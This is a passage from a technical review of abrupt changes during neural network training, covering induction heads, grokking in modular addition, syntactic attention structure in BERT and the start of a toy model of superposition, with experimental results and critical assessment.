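Singh and colleagues wanted to know why the circuit appears suddenly. They trained two-layer, attention-only transformers with eight heads per layer on an artificial task. Each sequence shows two images of characters, each followed by a label, and then a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The model must give the matching label. The labels are random in every sequence, so the model has to use the context rather than memorise them.

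The loss first stalls at about 0.69, where the model splits its guess between the two labels it has just seen. It then falls almost to zero as induction heads form, and accuracy reaches 99.99%. Singh and colleagues suggest that the plateau may be a saddle point, which would make this a dynamical transition, but their proof that a saddle exists covers only a simplified model.

All eight heads in the second layer became induction heads to some degree. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and removing any other single head barely affected it. When Singh and colleagues removed every second-layer head except the strongest, the model still scored 98%. The heads' effects add up, but the heads can also substitute for one another, so removing them one at a time can understate how much each is able to contribute.

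To study how the circuit forms, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping. They override chosen activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it runs, for the whole of training. One part of the circuit then works perfectly from the first step, and the network has to learn only the rest. They applied it to a single second-layer head:

| What the experimenters supplied from the start | What the loss did |
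|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention in one first-layer head | Similar plateau and fall |
| The first layer's whole contribution to matching | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 iterations |
| The first layer's contribution and the copying | Close to a smooth exponential |
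| Perfect attention in the induction head | Smooth exponential |

They infer that three parts interact to produce the sudden fall: the first layer copies the previous token, the induction head matches query to key, and the network copies the label to the output. Researchers had often assumed that the last part was easy. As in the two-factor model, the plateau appears only when the network has to learn several parts together.

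A sharp overall change therefore doesn't require a part that can only be learned abruptly. This conclusion applies to the three parts, but not to whole heads. When Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one active head in the second layer, the loss in each still plateaued and then fell suddenly, usually later than in the full network.

The three parts don't look gradual in an ordinary run either. Singh and colleagues took checkpoints from normal training and supplied perfect attention only while measuring how well the model copied labels. This measure also stalled and then changed suddenly. The model learns copying smoothly when the rest of the circuit already works, but in a normal run the other parts delay it, so checkpoints alone would not have revealed that copying can be learned smoothly.

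The division into parts also helps to explain delays in the sudden fall in loss. With more classes of image, the fall came later, and the clamped runs showed that matching, but not copying, had become slower to learn. With more possible labels, copying became slower to learn instead. Each delay appeared in the part where one would expect it, which makes the division more convincing than the loss curves alone would.

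*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports the converse intervention on another small task. It describes the network by 19 numbers, three of which together implement an induction head. When the experimenters let training change only those three, the head emerged in much the same way and slightly faster. So the other 16 were not needed for the drop in loss.

For small artificial tasks, the evidence linking the circuit to the loss curve comes from experiments that altered training itself. These experiments also support the commenter's suspicion that the s-shape comes from learning several components together. But Singh and colleagues' networks are tiny, and one run took about seven minutes on a 2018 laptop. The clamps also change the problem, since no part of a real network learns with the other parts working perfectly from the first step. The experiments don't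 show whether the same three parts set the timing in a large model trained on ordinary text.

### Whether "induction" describes what the heads do

The October 2023 commenter was reluctant to use the name "induction heads" because these heads probably do several things that induction describes poorly. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, estimated how much of their effect induction explains in a replication published alongside Olsson and colleagues' paper. He replaced the attention of heads in two-layer models with idealised versions and measured how much of the increase in loss from ablating each head this avoided. For the previous-token head, attending only to the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%. Including matches on two tokens in a row raised this to about 75%, leaving about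 a quarter of the head's effect unexplained.

Olsson and colleagues agree that the heads do more, and treat this as support for their hypothesis. In their 13-billion-weight model, they found heads that copy repeated random tokens, as the definition requires, but also do something more abstract. One attends to the corresponding word when the same sentence appears in English, French and German. Another works on lists in which each line pairs a month or colour with an animal or fruit, then gives a number for the type of pair. It gives about 65% of its attention to earlier lines with the same type of pair. They suggest that literal copying may be a special case of a more general operation that finds something similar earlier in the text and continues the same way.

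The reply is plausible, but it rests on a few chosen examples, which can't show how much of a typical head's behaviour fits the general description. It also leaves a gap in the argument about the bump, because the prefix-matching score measures literal matching. The score can show when that behaviour appears, but not that it produced all of the improvement.

"In-context learning" is ambiguous too. Olsson and colleagues mean that later tokens are easier to predict than earlier ones, while many other researchers mean learning a task from a few worked examples in the prompt. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) cites Yin and Steinhardt (2025), who found that a different set of heads, called function vector heads, performs the second kind. That finding is compatible with the link between induction heads and the bump,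 but it narrows what the bump implies about a model's abilities.

### Larger models and other training settings

Aoyama and colleagues asked when induction heads form in models trained on ordinary text. They trained models with 50 to 350 million weights and added published models of up to 7 billion. They fitted a formula for the number of training steps before the heads begin to form:

steps ≈ 574,000 / (*B*^0.37 · *C*^0.62),

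where *B* is the number of sequences in each batch and *C* is the number of tokens in each sequence. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 steps, or 46 million tokens. With 512 sequences of the same length, it gives about 780 steps, but 407 million tokens. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference.

The formula may not carry over to every training set-up. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on about a million tokens per step, in sequences of 8,192 tokens. With these values, the formula gives about 375 million tokens, well before the reported 1 to 3 billion. Part of the gap could come from definitions, since Aoyama and colleagues date the start of the rise, while Olsson and colleagues give a whole window. The slow increase in the learning rate may also have delayed the heads. In addition, the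 sequences were four times as long as the longest in Aoyama and colleagues' own training runs.

For models with billions of weights, this evidence is again only about timing, and it is available for few published models. Aoyama and colleagues found that only the Pythia family had early enough checkpoints. The first checkpoint of the OLMo models they considered comes after 4 billion tokens, when the heads have probably already formed. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* compares Pythia, OLMo and the related OLMoE at about a billion weights, using the same artificial induction test, to see whether the timing is similar across training texts and architectures.

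The order of events also depends on how behaviour is measured. In Aoyama and colleagues' runs, the prefix-matching score rose a little earlier than the model's accuracy at completing repeated pairs. Accuracy counts a completion as correct only when the model ranks the right token first. The right token's average rank among all 50,257 candidates improved at about the same time as the prefix-matching score. So some of the delay between the change in attention and the change in behaviour comes from the all-or-nothing scoring.

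The abruptness that gave this change its name depends partly on the training data. Aoyama and colleagues varied the share of training passages that contain a repeated pair of tokens, keeping the batch size and sequence length fixed. More repetition made the prefix-matching score rise more steeply but did not significantly affect when the rise began. Shorter sequences made the rise later and more gradual, and with sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, induction heads never formed.

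In a separate set of experiments, they varied how often pairs repeat and how reliably the first token predicts the second, and found an approximate boundary between the settings where induction heads form and those where they don't. This is closer to a physicist's sense of a phase transition than the bump in the loss, because the experimenter controls both quantities. To be a phase transition in that sense, though, the boundary would also have to sharpen with size.

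## Modular addition: sudden accuracy from a gradually built circuit

In modular addition, the count starts again from zero at a fixed number, as on a twelve-hour clock, where 9 + 5 is 2. Small networks that learn this task often memorise their training examples early, then start getting new examples right much later and quite suddenly. For some of these networks, researchers understand the learned algorithm well enough to measure how much of it exists at each point in training.

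### Grokking

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) discovered and named this delay in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers to fill in the tables of arithmetic operations, with each number presented as an arbitrary symbol. In their main example, they trained the network on half of the table for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of that half right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of generalising until step 100,000 and needed close to a million steps to do equally well.

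Grokking means that a network improves on unseen examples long after it has fitted its training examples. The term refers to this delay, and the improvement itself can be gradual. In the division example, accuracy on unseen examples rose somewhere between step 100,000 and step 1,000,000. That interval fills one sixth of a logarithmic axis that runs from one to a million, but nine tenths of a linear one.

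The delay depends on the amount of training data. Power and colleagues measured this for one task, combining permutations of five objects. When the training set was about 25 to 30% of the table, removing one percentage point of training data lengthened the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%. With larger training sets, the two curves stayed closer together.

### The algorithm, on one sum

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Each step used all the training pairs, so it was also one epoch, a full pass through the training data. The researchers also used weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. The network fitted its training pairs early and generalised to the rest after around 10,000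 epochs.

The network turns numbers into angles. For a whole number *k*, called a frequency, the number *n* becomes an angle of *n* · *k*/113 full turns. Adding numbers then means adding angles. A sum and its remainder after division by 113 have the same angle, because 113 corresponds to exactly *k* full turns. This network uses the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

Take 100 + 20, which is 120, or 7 modulo 113:

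1. The embedding, which converts each input symbol into a list of numbers, supplies the cosine and sine of the angles for 100 and for 20.
2. The attention and MLP layers multiply these together to get the cosine and sine of the combined angle, using identities such as cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*.
3. For each candidate answer, the output layer computes the cosine of the difference between the combined angle and the candidate's angle, and adds the results for the five frequencies.

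The candidate with the highest total is the network's answer. With equal weight on each frequency (the real network's weights differ somewhat), three of the 113 candidates score as follows:

| Candidate | *k* = 14 | *k* = 35 | *k* = 41 | *k* = 42 | *k* = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 15 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |

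Frequency 14 alone hardly separates 15 from the correct answer. Adding the others leaves a wide margin.

Nanda and colleagues checked this description in several ways. The weights and activations repeat at regular intervals as the inputs increase. A weighted sum of the five cosines accounts for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Of the 512 neurons in the MLP layer, 433 closely match a simple function of a single frequency. When they deleted everything but the key frequencies from the output scores, the loss fell by 70%. When they instead deleted the part of the MLP layer's output that carries those frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 a network would get by giving every answer the same probability.

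This evidence is much more complete than the evidence for induction heads, because it covers what the components compute as well as whether the network needs them. Four more runs with different random seeds learned the same algorithm but used other frequencies. Later work found that small changes in the settings or the starting weights can lead a network to learn a different algorithm, so the description doesn't fit every network that learns modular addition.

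### Progress that the test curve hides

Knowing the algorithm allowed Nanda and colleagues to construct two progress measures, numbers that track how far the mechanism has formed:

- *Restricted loss* is the loss after deleting everything except the key frequencies from the output scores. It falls as the circuit becomes able to solve the task without help from the rest of the network.
- *Excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples after deleting only the key frequencies. It stays low while the network relies on memorised answers and rises as it comes to rely on the circuit.

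They used these measures to divide training into three periods:

| Period | Epochs | Test loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

For about 8,000 epochs, the training and test losses were both flat while the circuit grew. The test loss dropped only when weight decay removed the memorised solution, after the circuit had formed. During training, deleting everything but the key frequencies improved the network's accuracy, so a usable circuit existed before its effect was visible in the full network's outputs. Someone who saw only the test curve would date the change in mechanism thousands of epochs too late.

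Some changes inside the network were not gradual, though. The restricted loss bends where the test loss starts to drop. During cleanup, the total size of the weights also fell sharply, and the remaining weights became concentrated on a few frequencies. So the drop in test loss corresponds to a fairly fast internal change, the removal of the old solution rather than the arrival of the new one.

The measures also rely on hindsight. As Barez and colleagues point out, researchers derive them from the finished mechanism and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues suggest a version of excluded loss that tests all 56 possible frequencies and takes the largest value. Researchers using it don't need to know the key frequencies in advance, but they still need to know that the network works with frequencies. Nanda and colleagues also had no way to predict when the test loss would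 drop.

Their experiments on other tasks show that a sudden drop in loss can happen without a delay between training and test improvement. A network trained on fresh five-digit addition examples at every step had no gap between training and test loss, since it almost never saw the same sum twice. Its loss still fell in several distinct drops as it learned the different digits of the answer. With only 700 training examples, the network grokked. On a task of continuing repeated sequences, which requires induction heads, the loss dropped sharply without a delay when the data was fresh, and with a delay when there were only 512 examples. Limited data therefore explains the gap between the training and test curves, but not the sharp drop.

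### Why the memorised solution gives way

*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes the switch to competition between two circuits, one that memorises and one that generalises. Once the network gets all the training answers right, it can still reduce the loss by increasing its logits, the output scores that determine how confident it is in each answer. This normally takes larger weights, which weight decay penalises. A circuit is more efficient if it produces the same logits with smaller weights. If the generalising circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network first memorises and then shifts its weights towards the generalising circuit, because this lowers the sum of the loss and the weight penalty.

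A simulation showed that these ingredients are enough to produce grokking. Both circuits were fixed lookup tables, and training adjusted only how strongly each contributed. Varma and colleagues made each strength a product of two numbers so that they could slow one circuit down. They took this idea from the 2022 forum post on multi-component learning. When both circuits learned at the same speed, the delay before generalisation disappeared, and when the generalising circuit was the less efficient one, the test loss never fell.

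Such a shift can produce a jump in accuracy. Suppose that, for an unseen pair, the generalising circuit adds *g* to the logit of the right answer, the memorising circuit adds *m* to the logit of one wrong answer, and *g* + *m* = 20. The right answer then has a probability of about 2% when *g* is 8, 50% when it is 10 and 98% when it is 12. The test loss changes less abruptly, falling from 12 to 4 as *g* goes from 4 to 8, while accuracy is still near zero. The calculation therefore fits a jump in accuracy, but not the long flat stretch in the test loss that Nanda and colleagues measured.

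The theory also implies a critical dataset size. A memorising circuit needs larger weights for every example it has to store, but a generalising circuit handles new examples at no extra cost. Memorising should be more efficient below some number of examples, and generalising above it. Varma and colleagues derived four predictions and tested them on modular addition:

- *Efficiency.* Networks trained on random labels, which they could only memorise, needed larger weights for the same logits as the dataset grew. Networks that relied on the trigonometric circuit did not.
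- *Ungrokking.* A network that had generalised perfectly went back to memorising when training continued on a small enough subset of the data. Final test accuracy, plotted against the size of the subset, went sharply from very high to near zero.
- *Weight decay.* The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to the ungrokking curve.
- *Semi-grokking.* Near the critical size, some networks improved late but only partially. This was clear in at least 6 of 200 runs, including one that ended at 83% accuracy. The theory allowed this outcome but did not require it.

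These results are impressive because nobody had reported ungrokking or semi-grokking before the theory led researchers to look for them. The ungrokking curve is also closer to a physicist's phase transition than the drop during training, because it plots the accuracy of networks trained to convergence against a quantity the experimenter sets.

The theory's main weakness is that it depends on weight decay. Power and colleagues used none in their million-step division run, so the theory doesn't cover the example that made grokking known. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent may itself favour efficient circuits. Nanda and colleagues, however, saw no grokking in their networks without some form of regularisation (a pressure towards simpler solutions), although dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, could replace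 weight decay. The theory also assumes that the generalising circuit develops slowly, and Varma and colleagues list the cause as an open question.

A delayed rise in accuracy can also occur without a circuit like this one, so the curves alone don't identify the mechanism. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a statistical method that involves no neural network. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) reports inducing grokking on tasks with images, language and molecules, and eliminating it on algorithmic tasks. The paper attributes grokking to a mismatch in how the training and test losses depend on the overall size of the weights.

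### Thresholds in noise and data

Physicists have described grokking as a phase transition in the sense used in physics. Žunkovič and Ilievski (2022), in *Grokking phase transitions in learning local rules with gradient descent*, did so for two simple, exactly solvable models. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, studied networks in which both layers learn. They added noise to gradient descent and let it run until the distribution of the weights stopped changing. That final distribution is a Bayesian posterior, and the theory describes networks at this equilibrium rather than during training.

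In their first model, the target depends on one hidden direction in the input, through a linear part and a smaller cubic part. The order parameter is the overlap between a neuron's input weights and that direction. The control parameter combines several settings:

*u* = *n*²*σ*ₐ² / (*σ*⁴*dN*),

where *n* is the number of examples, *σ*² the noise, *d* the number of inputs, *N* the number of neurons and *σ*ₐ² a scale for the output weights. More data or less noise increases *u*. Below a critical value, about 30.2 for the cubic part they chose, the most probable overlap is zero. At the critical value, overlaps near +1 and −1 become equally probable. They appear at a distance from zero instead of growing out of it, which makes the transition first-order.

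This result is exact only in a limit where *n*, *d* and *N* grow without bound at fixed relative rates. Rubin and colleagues also trained ensembles of 200 networks at several sizes. A transition at a noise level of about 0.18 became sharper as the networks grew, as expected of a phase transition.

Just past the threshold, only some neurons switch, much as droplets form in a vapour before all of it condenses. The network's average output therefore changes slope abruptly at the transition but doesn't jump. For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues solved the theory's equations numerically with a modulus of 401. As the noise fell from 0.227 to 0.175, the range in which switched and unswitched neurons coexist, the error shrank by 30%. The calculation includes every possible pair of inputs, leaving none for a test set, so it shows the network acquiring new features but can't show delayed generalisation.

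This neither contradicts nor confirms the gradual growth that Nanda and colleagues found, because their curves follow one network through training, while each noise level in Rubin and colleagues' plots represents networks that have finished changing. A network can move slowly from one equilibrium to another even if there is a threshold between them. The network does learn the same kind of weight pattern in both accounts, since the new patterns in the equilibrium theory are also cosines.

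Rubin and colleagues connect their transition to training time only by analogy. They note that networks often behave similarly as a function of time and of dataset size, but time is not one of their control parameters. Their theory therefore doesn't justify calling sudden changes in training genuine phase transitions, although *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) treats it as the strongest justification for doing so and lists training time among the quantities that drive the transition.

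In *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*, a forum post from a weekend hackathon, Nina Rimsky and Dmitry Vaintrob took a Bayesian approach to modular addition. They estimated the learning coefficient, which measures how degenerate the loss is near a given set of weights and is lower for simpler solutions. An estimate for a fully trained network describes the solution, not how training reached it. A commenter on the post examined the early checkpoints and could not tell from the learning coefficient where the network started to generalise. The coefficient did begin to rise faster, but the falling training loss might explain that. These estimates are therefore not evidence for or against the account of gradual growth.

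### Grokking in language-model pretraining

Small networks are trained on the same few thousand examples thousands of times, but a large language model processes most of its training text about once, so it is not obvious that it could grok. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, looked for grokking in OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model with seven billion weights. Its layers contain many subnetworks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them.

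They had to adapt the definition. They counted a training text as memorised from the step when its loss became low and stayed there. To measure generalisation, they briefly fine-tuned each checkpoint to follow instructions, then tested it on benchmarks in mathematics, code, common sense and specialised knowledge. They found no global grokking, in which the model memorises most of the data together and most test performance jumps later, but they did report "local" grokking. They grouped training texts by when the model memorised them and benchmark questions by when its answers became consistently correct, then paired groups with similar content. In the pairs they show, benchmark accuracy jumped well after the training loss had flattened, and the delay was longer for texts that the model memorised later.

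Sorting the questions produces part of this pattern, because a group of questions that all become consistently correct at the same checkpoint will show a jump there even if accuracy over all questions rises smoothly. The lag is more informative than the jump, but it depends on how well the pairing links training texts to the questions they help with. The analysis also uses only ten evenly spaced checkpoints, too few to show how sudden an improvement was. Li and colleagues acknowledge that, since the model had seen most texts only once, a low loss on them need not mean memorisation in Power and colleagues' sense.

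Their internal measurements are closer to a progress measure. After the loss on a set of texts had stabilised, different texts took more similar routes through the experts, and the experts used for each text became more consistent from layer to layer. Both measures correlated strongly with benchmark results. This suggests that the model kept reorganising while its training loss stayed flat, as the modular addition network did. But Nanda and colleagues derived their measures from a known algorithm, which they checked by ablation. The expert routes show that processing changed but don't identify a circuit that produces the better answers.

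## Syntax in BERT: attention structure that appears before the skill

Researchers worked out the full algorithm of the modular addition network, but nobody has done this for BERT, a language model trained on ordinary text. Some of BERT's attention heads link grammatically related words, and researchers can score this pattern without knowing the algorithm. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) tracked the pattern through training. It formed during a steep fall in the loss, shortly before the model got better at grammar. They then trained new models while suppressing or encouraging the pattern, to test whether the skill depends on it.

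### Scoring the structure and the skill

BERT learns by masked language modelling. The training program hides 15% of the tokens in a passage, and the model predicts each hidden token from the text on both sides of it.

A dependency parse describes a sentence as a tree in which every word except the root has a parent that it modifies or completes. In "the bird builds ugly nests", the parent of "ugly" is "nests", and the parent of "nests" is "builds". In a trained BERT, one attention head might link adjectives to their nouns, and another might link objects to their verbs. Chen and colleagues call this specialisation syntactic attention structure.

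*Sudden Drops in the Loss* measures syntactic attention structure with the unlabelled attachment score (UAS), the share of words whose grammatical parents can be correctly identified from attention. A head's prediction for a word's parent is the word with the strongest attention link to it, in either direction. The score uses the most accurate head for each type of grammatical relation. The paper computes UAS on 1,000 *Wall Street Journal* documents, with an automatic parser's output as the correct answers. A high score shows that some heads track grammar, but not that the model uses them.

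They measured grammatical skill with BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. One sentence in each pair is acceptable and the other isn't, as in "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". They scored each sentence by hiding one token at a time and combining the log probabilities the model gave to the hidden tokens. The model is correct if the acceptable sentence scores higher, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

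### Two events within one fall

Chen and colleagues trained BERT with three random seeds. In each run, the loss fell steeply between about steps 20,000 and 30,000, or 2.6 to 3.9 billion tokens into training. UAS jumped at the start of this fall, at about step 20,000 according to *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg*, an account of the work by co-author Saphra. UAS then levelled off, and BLiMP accuracy began to rise sharply as the loss kept falling.

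To date the two events, they looked for the sharpest upward bend in each curve *f*, which is the step *t* that maximises

[*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)],

where Δ is a fixed interval, such as 5,000 steps. This rule also returns a date for a gentle curve, so it can't establish that a change was abrupt. But both changes stayed sharp when Chen and colleagues replaced the all-or-nothing scores with continuous ones: the amount of attention on the correct word, and the relative probability of the acceptable sentence.

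Dating the heads and the skill separately gives stronger evidence than the loss curve alone, because a steep fall in the loss could come from learning almost anything. If the model needs information from the heads for grammar, the heads shouldn't form after the skill does, and the measurements could have shown that they did. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra similarly argues that a structure responsible for a function should arise together with it.

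The attention structure forming before the grammatical skill still doesn't prove that it causes the skill. Simple attention patterns may be quicker to learn than difficult grammar, with no connection between the two. Accuracy on some BLiMP tasks also fell when the structure formed, before the average rose.

Evidence from other models is mixed. In five public BERT runs with saved checkpoints, UAS and BLiMP accuracy both rose within the first 20,000 steps, but the checkpoints were too far apart to show which rose first. The timing evidently depends on details of the training set-up. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, found the same order in models that read only from left to right, where UAS rose suddenly before BLiMP accuracy improved.

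In 25 fully trained BERT models that differed only in their random seeds, Chen and colleagues found no significant correlation between the strength of the attention structure (UAS) and either grammatical skill (BLiMP accuracy) or the loss. Saphra suggests that seeds may not vary the structure enough to affect behaviour.

### Changing the structure during training

To test the connection directly, Chen and colleagues added a regulariser, an extra term in the loss:

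total loss = masked-word loss + *λ* · Σ *γ*(*i*, *j*).

The sum covers pairs of grammatically linked words. For each pair, *γ* is the strongest attention from *i* to *j* in any head, plus the strongest from *j* to *i*. A positive *λ* penalises this attention and a negative one rewards it. Because *γ* uses the strongest head, the penalty applies even if only one head has the pattern. The regulariser needs a parse of the training text, so Chen and colleagues automatically parsed the Wikipedia part of their data.

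The table gives averages over three seeds and includes models in which they suppressed the structure for only the first 3,000 steps. For GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, they fine-tuned each model before testing it.

| Training | Loss at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 | BLiMP at 100,000 | BLiMP at 300,000 | GLUE at 100,000 | GLUE at 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 1.55 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
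| Structure encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Structure suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Encouraging the structure made it form earlier, and grammatical skill and loss also improved earlier, but the loss ended up much higher than the ordinary model's. At 100,000 steps, the ordinary model gave hidden tokens a geometric mean probability about 1.9 times as high. Stronger syntactic attention therefore isn't better for the model overall, even though BLiMP accuracy didn't suffer.

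With the structure suppressed throughout training, UAS never jumped. The loss started to fall at around 6,000 steps, well before the usual drop, but then fell more slowly. Loss stayed higher than in ordinary training, and BLiMP accuracy stayed lower.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the structure is necessary for grammatical capabilities, but these results don't support so strong a claim. Guessing would score 0.50. At 100,000 steps, the ordinary models scored 24 points above chance and the suppressed models 17. At 300,000 steps, the ordinary models scored 25 points above chance and the suppressed models 12, with a standard error of about five points on each average. The paper's discussion makes the more careful claim that certain capabilities depend on the structure and that the model eventually finds other ways to represent some of them.

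Suppressing the structure only briefly made it form earlier than in ordinary training, and UAS rose more sharply. Suppressing it for 3,000 steps also led to a slightly lower loss at 100,000 steps, but this advantage was gone by 300,000 steps. Chen and colleagues had picked 3,000 steps because that duration gave the lowest loss, which may exaggerate the benefit.

Longer suppression delayed and weakened the jump in UAS until the jump disappeared. Models did worst when the penalty ended during the early change that begins around step 6,000. Ending it after that change did less damage, although the structure then no longer formed suddenly. The results were similar when every model trained for 50,000 steps after the penalty ended, so differences in recovery time alone don't explain them.

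### An alternative strategy, and what remains uncertain about cause

The early fall in the suppressed models' loss suggests that they learn something else when they can't learn syntactic attention. Chen and colleagues argue that these models rely on distant words and the general meaning of a passage. To test this, they hid one word in text segments of different lengths. The suppressed models first improved at using long segments, then at using shorter and shorter ones. Their attention also depended less on how close words were. The paper is inconsistent about whether their attention was more or less concentrated on a few words, so its account of the strategy is tentative.

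BERT's loss curve can therefore bend when the model is learning something other than syntactic attention. The suppressed models' curve looked smooth after this bend, even though their performance on individual segment lengths was improving in separate jumps.

Like the smeared-key change in the induction-head experiment, the regulariser acts from the start of training. Using it to discourage attention between grammatically linked words impairs the model's grammar, and using it to encourage that attention makes the skill appear earlier.

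It is still uncertain whether the syntactic heads themselves are responsible for the skill. Grammatically linked words are often close together, so the penalty may discourage attention to nearby words in general. A comparison penalty on equally close words with no grammatical link would help to separate the two effects. Chen and colleagues accept that their intervention might affect some closely related factor, but they argue that it targets syntax specifically and that the skill always followed the structure when they changed the structure's timing. They identify an attention pattern but not a complete circuit, because they don't explain how the model turns the heads' information into a judgement about a sentence.

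Aoyama and Wilcox applied a similar penalty to two-layer versions of GPT-2 and also got very low UAS and lower BLiMP scores. They caution that a penalty on the known heads may not block everything else that normally changes at the same time, because researchers don't fully understand the mechanism.

The heads may also matter less once training is over. *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) tested four heads that normally attend from a verb to its subject in the smallest GPT-2 model. The test used sentence openings such as "The flower by the bed is", where "blooming" fits the flower and "made" fits the bed. The model averaged 0.94 on a scale where 1 means it treats the correct noun (here, the flower) as the subject and 0 means it treats the wrong noun (the bed) as the subject. It still averaged 0.72 when the four heads were forced to attend only to the wrong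 noun.

Redirecting four random heads had a larger effect than redirecting the syntactic ones in 12% of simulations on this measure, and in 3.5% on a measure that covers every possible next word. Timkey and Linzen suggest that other parts of the network may carry the same information, or that the heads are a remnant of an earlier stage when they mattered more. They couldn't test the second idea because GPT-2's intermediate checkpoints aren't public. Their results come from 48 sentences and a different model from the one Chen and colleagues studied. The two findings don't contradict each other, because a network may need a structure to acquire a skill and rely on it less afterwards.

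### Measuring training by distance instead of steps

Even when the vertical axis shows a continuous measure, a change can look sudden because the horizontal axis counts training steps, which don't all move the weights the same distance. Suppose the optimiser (the procedure that updates the weights) moved them five times as far per step between steps 20,000 and 30,000. Those 10,000 steps would cover as much distance as 50,000 ordinary ones. The steep fall might then show only that the weights were moving faster.

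The training schedule doesn't provide an obvious cause. The learning rate stopped rising at step 10,000 and declined steadily afterwards. To check for less obvious causes, Chen and colleagues plotted the loss, UAS and BLiMP accuracy against three other measures of progress:

- *Weight norm*: the distance of the weights from zero.
- *Distance from initialisation*: the straight-line distance between the current weights and the starting weights.
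- *Path length*: the total distance travelled, approximated by adding up the straight-line distances between successive checkpoints.

If longer steps fully explained the sudden changes, the changes should become gradual when plotted against path length. They stayed abrupt on all three axes. Path length is the most direct test, although the approximation misses any back-and-forth movement between checkpoints. Whether the step axis is linear or logarithmic matters little here too. The fall from step 20,000 to step 30,000 takes up about 3% of the width of either a linear axis from zero to 300,000 or a logarithmic axis from one to 300,000.

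The test rules out a simple change in step size, but not every effect of the optimiser. Moving the weights a short distance can change a network's outputs greatly in one direction and hardly at all in another, so equal distances needn't mean equal amounts of learning. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the abrupt changes might disappear with a better choice of architecture and optimiser settings. Testing that would require new runs with different settings rather than a replot of an existing run.

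On all of these axes, training time is also tied to the amount of text the model has seen. Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, separated the two by training a smaller BERT on fixed datasets of different sizes. For each run, they used the checkpoint with the lowest held-out loss. UAS rose sharply over a particular range of dataset sizes, which suggests that the structure needs a certain amount of data as well as enough training.

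Catteau and colleagues derive a true phase transition in a simplified attention model, with dataset size as the control parameter, in the limit where the amount of data and the number of dimensions grow together. The derivation relies on an assumption that they check only numerically. Their comparison with BERT is only qualitative, so it doesn't show that BERT undergoes the same transition.

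## A toy model of superposition: two formal definitions compared

The toy model of superposition is small enough that researchers can calculate many of its critical points exactly and sample its posterior numerically. The main version discussed below has only 18 parameters, whereas BERT is far too large for anyone to list the critical points of its loss. Murfet relied on the toy model in his 2023 reply because both dynamical and Bayesian transitions occur in it.

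### Storing more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built the model to study how a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is one number in the input, standing for some property such as a floppy ear in a picture. Each feature is zero with a probability called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network is an autoencoder, which means that it tries to reproduce its input after squeezing it through a smaller hidden layer:

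output = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*Wx* + *b*).

The matrix *W* turns the list of features *x* into a shorter list, and *W*ᵀ expands it back to the original length. The biases *b* are adjustable constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each feature has its own column of *W*, which we can picture as an arrow in the hidden space.

Features with arrows at right angles don't interfere with each other, but a two-dimensional space has room for only two such arrows. With more arrows, an active feature also changes the network's output for other features. ReLU removes this interference when it would push an output below zero, and sparse features are rarely active together. Storing extra features this way, called superposition, therefore helps when features are sparse. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two hidden dimensions on five features of varying importance. With dense features, the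 network represented only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it represented four, as two pairs of opposite arrows, and at 90% it represented all five as a pentagon.

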